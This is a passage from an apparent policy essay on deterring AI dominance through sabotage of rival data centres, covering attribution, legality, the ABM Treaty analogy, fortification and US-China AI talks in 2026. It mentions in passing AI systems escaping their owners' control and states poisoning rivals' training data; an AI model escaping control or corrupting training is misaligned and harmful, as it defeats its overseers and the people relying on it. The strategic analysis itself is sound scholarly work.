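A single strike would probably not stop a project that could move to other sites, so the attacker would soon have to decide whether to strike more of them. A rival might tolerate the loss of one data centre but not of a hundred, and nobody knows how it would respond to losing ten. Some crises might escalate without these intermediate steps. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled harassment short of war could turn a minor crisis directly into a major one.

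### Accident or attack?

Faults often interrupt large training runs. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, on roughly 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. An attacker who made those chips fail a fifth more often would add some 500 interruptions to the roughly 2,500 expected over 54 days. In a new data centre, the developer would have no record of the normal failure rate to compare this with.

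Besides giving an attacker cover, frequent failures can lead a government to mistake an accident for sabotage. Suppose that in quiet times officials think 5 per cent of serious failures are sabotage, and engineers find a clue that is three times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The estimated chance of sabotage rises to about 14 per cent. In a crisis, officials might start at 50 per cent, and the same clue would raise their estimate to 75 per cent. Each side would therefore be quickest to blame the other in a crisis, when a mistake could do the most harm.

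In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that commanders who can't tell an enemy's hacking from faults in their own systems will be less confident about starting any complex operation. If both sides have these doubts, he thinks they could be a mild force for peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a worse case, in which hackers have already compromised one side's forces without that side knowing. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win, because doubt restrains only leaders who suspect that their systems are weak.

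### Does it matter who did it?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a bid for dominance even if the victim does not know who did it. Mueller argues that it is very hard to deter a state with threats of retaliation if it expects its attack to stay secret.

The two claims are compatible, because Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter the racing state and Mueller discusses how to deter the saboteur. But secrecy makes sabotage harder to limit. The prospect of retaliation discourages a nuclear power from trying a small attack to see what happens, but it doesn't discourage a saboteur who expects to stay hidden.

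The victim may also retaliate against the wrong country. When malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, its code contained false clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A third country could use the same trick to slow both AI powers or set them against each other. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds that AI-made disinformation could help hide the culprit.

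Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because the rival may blame the failure on faulty chips. A state that wants its warning understood has to reveal that it was responsible, which risks the retaliation that secrecy would have avoided.

Secrecy has sometimes helped to contain a war. Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew this and kept quiet, partly because publicity would have brought demands for a wider war. Both governments knew the truth and hid it from the public, but a government that can't trace an act of sabotage has no such understanding with the attacker. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects, so a government that needed a long delay would have reason to turn to attacks it could not hide.

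### What else the data centre does

An attack meant to stop one training run may hit much more. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the same data centres often serve both armed forces and civilians. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, for example, interrupted banking and payments. Cyberattacks can spread further. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, reached companies around the world and disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

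An attack on a data centre is harder to interpret when the military also uses it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases, so the American data centres that a rival would most want to sabotage are more likely to hold military systems than the ones Iran hit.

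If China struck an American site to stop a training run and also cut off software that the Pacific fleet was using to plan operations, Washington might reasonably take this for the start of an invasion of Taiwan. The nuclear scholar James Acton warned in 2018 of a similar danger with satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

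A country might encourage this confusion on purpose. The proposal recommends remote sites, but Mueller mentions placing assets near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. A state serious about racing might prefer this, since the danger to its own citizens would help protect its project.

**Sites in third countries.** A country may rely on data centres abroad, and UNIDIR warns that a state at war may feel compelled to attack sites in neutral countries. Just Security gives the example of Israel's military intelligence, which reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. An enemy that bombed those servers would have attacked a NATO member. Iran has already bombed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. By Just Security's analysis, Iran's bombardment of the two countries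 started an armed conflict with each of them.

The two countries also bore much of the lasting damage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the long outage had put the region's multibillion-dollar AI plans in doubt.

A private company that owns an AI project might hide a break-in to protect its reputation, or blame foreign hackers for its own mistakes, and the government would have to decide what to do partly on the company's evidence. The American government also has not settled how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that no US office is responsible for extending deterrence to attacks on AI, and it asks researchers to work out which responses should follow the theft of weights, sabotage or the coercion of staff. Mueller thinks attacks below some level would not bring a nuclear reply, but expects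 even the defender to be unsure what that level is.

The war with Iran shows how a list of targets can grow, but not whether striking a data centre would start a war, because the war had already begun. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran in March, and that on 31 March Iranian state media threatened a dozen more American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In July Iran said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

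### Paths to nuclear war

*Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, treats deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, but describes several ways a deterrence regime could lead to nuclear war.

One path to escalation begins with better security. A well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in its own software, and improved surveillance could keep out spies. If hackers and insiders could no longer get in, rivals would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. A frightened state would face the same choice under imperfect security if it lacked the skill to break in or could not do enough damage once inside. Even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed to cause severe, precisely aimed damage with cyberattacks.

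A mistake could then start the fighting. If one side began to hide its work, the other might wrongly conclude that a certain data centre was training the most advanced system yet and bomb it. Some leaders may also not believe in MAIM and carry on with a project because they do not expect an attack. The paper cites the saying that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, which is associated with President Kennedy and the Cuban missile crisis. On the most dangerous day of that crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

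The regime would also be temporary, because AI projects would eventually stop needing giant data centres. Rivals that had not reached an agreement by then would still be threatening sabotage.

Mueller is less worried about accidental war. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that governments choose war rather than stumble into it, and he expects the enormous harm a war between great powers would cause to keep deterring them. Small attacks concern him more, because they seem to take little effort and carry little risk but can still escalate. He advises governments not to try secret sabotage against a serious adversary unless they are prepared for it to be exposed. If he is right, a blurred threshold won't start a war by itself, but it could lead a government to choose war based on false information.

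*Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that it is unclear whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. A race could speed up the spread of autonomous weapons, make nuclear forces easier to find and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

The answer also depends on how long the race or deterrence would last. Suppose a race brings a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and ends after three years, while deterrence brings a 1 per cent chance each year and lasts for ten. The total risk is about 9 per cent for the race and nearly 10 per cent for deterrence. These figures leave out the consequences of somebody winning the race, which could be worse than anything before it. But even a fairly safe standoff becomes dangerous if it lasts long enough, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues need it to end in an agreement.

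### Is sabotage legal?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions. The target state may consent, the Security Council may authorise force, or a state may defend itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so a government that bombed either country's AI project would have to claim self-defence.

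The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamer *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the ship, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An intelligence recursion that might produce superintelligence in a year would leave time for deliberation. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

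The law restricts cyber sabotage less strictly. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning a rival's training data would probably not amount to a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. It might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. A public policy of sabotaging projects until the rival gives up a kind of research looks much like coercion. Quiet sabotage with no stated demand would be easier to defend legally, but it would not give the rival the clear warning that the proposal recommends.

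A missile strike would trigger the law of armed conflict, which permits attacks only on military objectives. According to Just Security, a data centre qualifies if it makes a real contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. Future use counts only if it is nearly certain. A commercial laboratory working towards superintelligence might therefore be protected, while an ordinary data centre already running military software would be a lawful target. MAIM's supporters want almost the reverse, since they hope to stop dangerous research and spare ordinary services.

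Lawyers also disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wants attackers to count the harm to its civilian parts.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that threatening sabotage is then proportionate self-defence. A frightened government could plausibly think this way, but it is a weak reading of the UN Charter, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a research project is not one. If norms did loosen, as they expect, any state could use the looser rule by describing a rival's research as a bid for domination. China, for example, could use it to justify bombing an American data centre.

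A treaty could provide a firmer legal basis for an attack. Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* declares that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, and authorises action to prevent it. A state that had signed would have consented to such action in advance, at least in principle. Against a state that hadn't signed, the parties could rely only on the draft's claim that self-defence may require preemptive action. That state could reply that it had suffered an armed attack and claim the right to strike back in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

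## Should data centres be left undefended, as the ABM Treaty left cities?

A government that expects attacks on its AI project will want to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China not to do so. Their precedent is the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up defending almost all their cities against long-range missiles. Most people find it odd that a country could be safer without defences, and so did the Soviet premier when an American first suggested it to him.

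### How interceptors can help the attacker

In the earlier example, a country with 1,000 warheads could still retaliate with 100 after a first strike. If the attacker has 100 interceptors and each stops a warhead 80 per cent of the time, about 20 warheads get through. With 200 interceptors, two for each warhead, about four get through. A leader who would never accept 100 nuclear explosions might risk four, or in a desperate crisis 20.

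If a country were struck first, the same 100 interceptors would stop only 80 of 1,000 incoming warheads. Interceptors are therefore worth much more to the side that attacks first, and a rival that sees them being built has reason to fear that their owner plans to strike first.

The rival's simplest response is to build more warheads. To land 100 again, it needs 180 to survive the first strike, so it must start with 1,800 if it still loses nine in ten. In this example, 100 interceptors lead to 800 new warheads, and the defender will then want more interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) warns of the same arms race.

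McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, he said that missile defences might start an arms race or even provoke a first strike on the country building them, presumably because its rival would rather attack before they were finished. Kosygin rejected this reasoning. Five years later his government signed a treaty whose preamble says that limiting missile defences would help curb the offensive arms race.

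### What the treaty said

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from defending its whole territory or preparing "a base for such a defense". It allowed two exceptions, one around the national capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres. NTI notes that the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota, finished its site there in 1975 and closed it within months.

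Neither of the ABM Treaty's exceptions threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, because a hundred interceptors could not save a country from thousands of warheads, and a defended silo field makes a first strike harder. The treaty also left both sides free to harden their silos and hide their submarines.

Several clauses dealt with defences that hardly existed yet. The treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or launchers that fired several interceptors at once. Because engineers might quietly upgrade ordinary anti-aircraft missiles to hit ballistic missiles, the treaty banned giving them that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode", which the other side had some chance of observing. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, since a large radar in the interior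 could also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a rival could spot one in the wrong place well before it could support a nationwide defence.

Under the ABM Treaty, each side used its own satellites and other instruments to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other side's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission discussed doubtful cases. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it stated which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

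### Violations, critics and the American exit

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. Soviet officials let American congressmen visit in 1987, and two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

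The rule on radars worked, because Washington found the violation while the radar was still unfinished. Critics could still say that Moscow had cheated and had taken six years to admit it. The United States strained the treaty too. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the text that would allow it to test space-based defences using new technology, tests that Reagan's missile defence programme required.

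Other critics objected to the treaty's purpose. Donald Brennan thought it perverse for a government to make its own people's vulnerability to attack a goal. The treaty also failed to curb offensive arms, despite the hope expressed in its preamble. The number of Soviet strategic warheads more than tripled by the late 1980s, although it might have risen even more if each side had also been trying to overwhelm the other's interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the treaty with making later cuts in both arsenals possible.

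President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against missiles from third countries such as North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to it. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that he gave notice on 13 December 2001 and that the United States left on 13 June 2002. No arms race followed at first. A month before the exit, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed an agreement to cut deployed warheads by about two thirds. In 2018, however, Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

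### Missile defence in 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from every adversary, including Russia and China. The aims of the programme, Golden Dome, have since narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage would focus on defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. He expects to complete that stage by 2028 and a more advanced one by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that met Trump's full order.

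Trump has asked Congress for another $18 billion for Golden Dome, but the Senate majority leader has indicated that the money is unlikely to come through. The programme's head has warned that it would probably end without additional funding (*Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, Aviation Week, 2026). The most ambitious part would put interceptors in space, and the ABM Treaty would have banned even testing them. The constellation does not exist yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

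Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, calculate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades. They say the country has still not shown that it can stop a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack, and they see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese strike. Even a limited attack, such as an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine, could involve 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

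Lamb and Grego also list "ragged retaliation", the few missiles a country could still launch after a first strike, among the smaller attacks that some experts want to stop. Stopping those missiles is the use of interceptors that the treaty's supporters feared most. Defending the national leadership is less alarming, because leaders who expect to survive have less need to launch on an uncertain warning. The treaty itself allowed a site around each capital.

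The United States and Russia are still vulnerable to each other's missiles 24 years after the treaty ended. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, attributes this far more to the physics of missile defence than to any American enthusiasm for being vulnerable. If data centres are as hard to protect as cities, AI powers will stay vulnerable whatever they agree. An agreement to leave data centres undefended would matter much more if they are easier to protect.

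### The proposed agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the powers reach an understanding not to fortify their data centres. They argue that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja later loosened the request, asking states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

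The cost of burying data centres is a weaker obstacle than the delay. Amazon alone is already investing on that scale, but a state that spent an extra four years digging would probably lose the race. An agreement against burial could still be useful, even though burial is unattractive. The superpowers also gave up defences that they did not expect to work well, and the ABM Treaty still gave each some assurance that the other would not try to build them. Burial may also become cheaper. The more serious gap is that the estimate covers only burial, and a state has many cheaper ways to protect a project.

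The table compares the treaty's main clauses with possible counterparts. Hendrycks and colleagues propose only the general understanding, and the rest of the middle column extends their idea.

| Clause of the ABM Treaty | Possible counterpart for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| No nationwide defence | No fortifying of the largest AI sites | Partly, since satellites can see digging but not better software |
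| One permitted site after 1974 | One permitted fortified site | Badly, since one site might be enough to finish a project |
| No sea-based, space-based or mobile defences, even in tests | No large data centres on the seabed or in other places that are hard to reach | Fairly well, while such sites are still rare or untried |
| No testing of other missiles against ballistic missiles | No upgrading of ordinary security to resist a state | Badly, since the same measures stop thieves and states |
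| No deliberate concealment | No hidden projects | Well in principle, but software and algorithms leave little for a satellite to see |
| Consultative commission | Regular meetings on doubtful cases | Well, if both governments appoint people with the authority to attend |
| Six months' notice of withdrawal | The same | Enough warning of burial, but a recursion could be half finished by then |

The ABM Treaty let the Soviet Union defend Moscow, which left the rest of the country exposed. A similar exception for data centres might protect more, because a state that could fortify one data centre of several gigawatts might need no others.

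### Holding a project hostage

MAD threatens a population, while MAIM threatens only an AI project. The ABM Treaty let both superpowers protect their weapons as well as they could while their people remained exposed. An agreement not to fortify data centres would do the reverse, leaving the source of the danger exposed and, if the sites are remote, sparing the people. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a rule that bombers had to stay parked on a few open airfields, the condition that alarmed Wohlstetter.

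Leaving data centres undefended could be dangerous by Schelling's reasoning, in which a government holds back while it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is below 1 − *qh*. Here *q* is the chance that sabotage works, and *h* is the value of being the only AI power if peace is worth 1. If a government values being the only AI power twice as much as peace (*h* = 2) and sabotage works nine times out of ten (*q* = 0.9), the threshold is −0.8, so the government attacks even a rival it trusts completely. If the rival's protection cuts the success rate to three in ten, the threshold rises to 0.4, and the government holds back unless it thinks the chance of an attack is at least 40%.

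MAIM, however, depends on sabotage succeeding. In the earlier payoff examples, sabotage had to succeed at least 55 per cent of the time to deter a state that risked only its project. At that rate Schelling's threshold is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, still negative. With these values, any protection weak enough for sabotage to deter a bid for dominance is too weak to discourage a greedy rival from sabotaging a harmless project.

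The conflict is less severe if the victim can sabotage the attacker in return. Destroying a data centre, unlike destroying parked bombers, leaves the victim able to retaliate, because its hackers and missiles are untouched. An attacker whose own data centres were just as exposed could not expect to keep its lead for long. If that made a successful attack worth only 0.8, the attacker's threshold would be 0.2 even if sabotage never failed. Mutual exposure can therefore restrain ambitious states of similar strength, but it is less likely to restrain a state that is far behind and has little to lose.

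### What would count as fortification?

Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect the weights of dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. A developer would do this by encrypting the weights, vetting its staff, cutting important machines off from the internet and posting guards at the doors. Each measure also makes sabotage by a state harder. A company could hardly leave a known flaw in its software for Chinese intelligence to use, because criminals would find it too.

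The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar overlap by focusing on tests, since an anti-aircraft missile becomes a concern when someone fires it at a ballistic target. Outsiders can't observe a comparable test of computer security. Governments could instead allow locks and encryption and forbid only measures against missiles, such as burial, thick concrete and air defences. Satellites could check much of that. But better locks and encryption would then leave missiles as a rival's only option, the danger that *Against racing to AGI* describes.

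Threats from third countries would soon strain even the ban on measures against missiles, as they strained the ABM Treaty. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, and any operator within range of such drones now has good reason to want stronger roofs and air defences. These would also stop some of a great power's cruise missiles. An agreement could allow defences in the Gulf and forbid them in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, but drones launched from a truck or a ship could also threaten sites where defences were forbidden.

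Leaving a project exposed would also be hard. Citing Hendrycks and colleagues, Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but he notes that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to several private companies. Those companies keep spare capacity and copies of their data in several regions so that a fire or a power cut does not ruin them. A government that wanted its AI industry to be fragile would have to forbid these ordinary precautions.

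### Is attack cheaper than defence?

Some attacks on an AI project could cost less than the decoys that help missiles get past interceptors, and, as Mueller pointed out, it is hard to deter cheap attacks by making them likely to fail. The defender has to guard data centres, power lines, chip supplies, software and people, and the attacker can choose whichever the defender has neglected. Each also needs a different kind of protection, since hardening a building against missiles does not stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

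Cheap attacks matter less when the damage is repairable. If one warhead in five gets past a city's defences, the city is destroyed, but an AI project can continue on its surviving hardware. By the earlier formula, a project with 12 months of work left would take nine years longer if it lost 90 per cent of its compute, but about ten months longer if defences halved the loss to 45 per cent. An owner that bought new chips would recover sooner in both cases, but a mediocre defence would still prevent most of the delay.

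The proposed agreement faces a serious difficulty, because states would be more tempted to cheat on it than the superpowers were on the ABM Treaty. Missile defences worked badly, so giving them up was easier. Partial protection of a data centre works quite well, and storing a copy of the weights on a drive in another state costs almost nothing. Mueller suggests that nuclear vulnerability may be unique because a few warheads can do so much harm, though he allows that AI could create something similar by making whole societies vulnerable.

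### The opposite lesson

Several RAND researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They argue that peace depended on forces that could survive an attack, so AI powers should make their projects able to survive one too. Mueller's chapter divides the ways to avert an attack into three strategies.

| Strategy | What the state does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Intercepts attacks; hides, hardens and duplicates its sites; may attack the rival's weapons first | It has to pay in advance, and the rival can strike whatever is left exposed |
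| Threaten and respond | Promises retaliation that goes beyond the rival's AI projects | The rival may doubt the promise or expect to stay hidden |
| Reassure and reward | Shares technology, shows its projects to the rival or leaves them exposed | Reputations change slowly, and a later government may break the promise |

He expects any sensible policy to mix all three but warns that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Sharing technology to calm a rival can also make the rival's attacks more effective. He finds spare capacity and the ability to trace attacks the most attractive measures, because neither gives a state much power to hurt others. But he doubts whether private companies would accept the loss of efficiency, since a spare data centre earns nothing while idle.

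Mazarr builds a policy called Resilient Equilibrium on the same preference. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign projects closely, invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society, from power grids to hospitals, to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. That preparation includes protecting the AI industry through measures such as hiding, dispersing, duplicating and actively defending it. Mazarr compares this with a secure second strike, since an attacker could not expect to get away with the attack.

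Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar proposal. "Rideout" recalls the nuclear planners' term for absorbing an attack before retaliating. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare countermeasures against new weapons that rivals might build with AI. Their goal is to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

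A promise not to attack does little to reassure a state that fears what its rival will do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, such as a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. One such guarantee would be hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities. They acknowledge that an enormous prize could outweigh the embarrassment of breaking a pledge, and that leaders who mean well today may change or lose office. They find encouragement in the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

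Patell and Guest think restraint is more promising if the rival's success is uncertain, as it usually would be. In the earlier example, a government expected to lose 500 if its rival became dominant and 50 from the risk of war if it attacked. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival's project will succeed. Its expected loss from waiting is 100, so it attacks. If the rival's assurances persuade it that the rival would abuse dominance only 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss falls to 60. If the rival instead protects its project so that attacks work only 70 per cent of the time, an attack averts an expected loss of 70. Either figure is still enough to justify an attack. Together, the two measures reduce the loss an attack would avert to 42, which is less than the 50 it would risk, so the government holds back. Reassurance and protection can therefore succeed in combination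 even when neither is very convincing alone.

The comparison with a second strike still has a flaw. A submarine that survives an attack is no more dangerous than it was before, but an AI project that survives keeps improving, so its survival alone does not create a stable balance between the two sides. Resilience is stabilising if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, because each side then has time to respond to what the other has built. If one project could leap to superintelligence within a year, protecting it from attack would make it harder for its rivals to prevent the outcome they fear.

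Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. These aims conflict, because if China did the same, neither country would see much. The superpowers managed a compromise over submarines, which each could count in the other's shipyards but could rarely find at sea. AI powers might similarly report how many advanced chips they own without saying where all of them are, though each would then be less sure what the other's chips were doing.

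### Would a fortified race cause panic?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They think a state that fortifies its project while refusing inspections and ignoring warnings would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of hostile intent. The logic resembles McNamara's at Glassboro. A rival that can sabotage a project today, but not after the tunnels are finished, has a reason to act now.

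Iran's fortification of its enrichment plant at Fordow alarmed its enemies and shortened the time they thought they had to act, but it still left room for a bargain. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was secretly building the plant inside a mountain. By early 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, was warning that Iran would soon reach a "zone of immunity", where Israeli bombs could no longer stop its programme. The digging caused as much alarm as the uranium. Israel did not attack then, and the United States, which could wait longer because it had bigger bombs, urged it to hold off. In 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025.

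Fordow was buried and secret, and the secrecy probably caused as much alarm as the rock. Hardened missile silos caused less alarm in the 1960s because each side could photograph the other's. McNamara read the new Soviet silos as a sign that Moscow was afraid. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as evidence of belligerence, which leaves little room for fear as a motive. A government that had seen foreign drones destroy data centres might harden its own out of fear. Its rivals would need other evidence, such as whether it allowed visits, to tell fear from ambition.

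Their reply is harder to answer when the danger is a loss of control. If a project escaped its owner's control, other states would want to be able to stop it, and a site built to withstand their missiles would prevent that. Resilient Equilibrium relies on better preparation against such accidents and offers no way to halt one abroad. A joint off-switch like the one Hendrycks and colleagues mention might let a site withstand attack and still be shut down, but both governments would have to trust a device that each had a motive to disable.

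The timing of a fortification also affects how rivals interpret it. Stronger roofs and spare power supplies across a whole industry, announced years in advance, look like precautions against drones and storms. If a state gave a single laboratory the same protection in the month its AI systems took over the research, rivals would probably conclude that the state was about to seek dominance and that they had only weeks to stop it.

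## Have governments and war games behaved as the proposal predicts?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a situation that states are already in or soon will be, so the conduct of the United States and China is evidence for or against it. If they are right, each government should see the other's leading AI projects as a threat to its survival, prepare to disrupt them and let the other know. Each should also hold back from an intelligence recursion because it expects sabotage. By December 2026 each government openly treated the other's AI as a security problem, but neither showed signs of slowing down for fear of an attack.

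### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, at a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some people compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Unlike the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, the AI channel came before any comparable crisis.

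The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the two governments are discussing the danger MAIM is meant to prevent. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

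Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Beijing has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

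After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer communication about AI's security risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

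The proposal recommends that rivals talk before a crisis, and they are now doing so. But Hendrycks and colleagues wanted them to discuss sabotage and the research that would provoke it. The agreements announced so far cover incidents and the use of AI in war, so a company in either country could start an intelligence recursion without breaking any of them. An incident channel is better suited to the main danger Mazarr expects, which is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a system escaping control, rather than a single bid for dominance.

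### Export controls and the American lead

The American government's declared policy is to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that a continued lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Both statements are closer to the race for superiority that Hendrycks and colleagues reject than to a standoff in which each side holds back.

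Washington's main instrument is its control over advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened that control with a rule on chip sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power. The rule restricts such sales in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for sales in five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is meant to stop Chinese users from remotely using chips they are not allowed to buy, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

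Export controls are the closest documented thing to a maiming attack. They slow a rival's projects, but openly, without damaging anything, and years before a recursion. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. So China has responded to this mild form of denial by trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. If it succeeds, a later threat to cut off the supply will be less effective.

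Washington allows H200 sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with fear of a decisive moment. A president who thought a Chinese project might be a year from dominating the United States would have little reason to license any advanced chips.

### What China's spy chief warned about

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Cowhig (2026) translated part of it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and says that China must treat it as a strategic industry and rely on its own strength.

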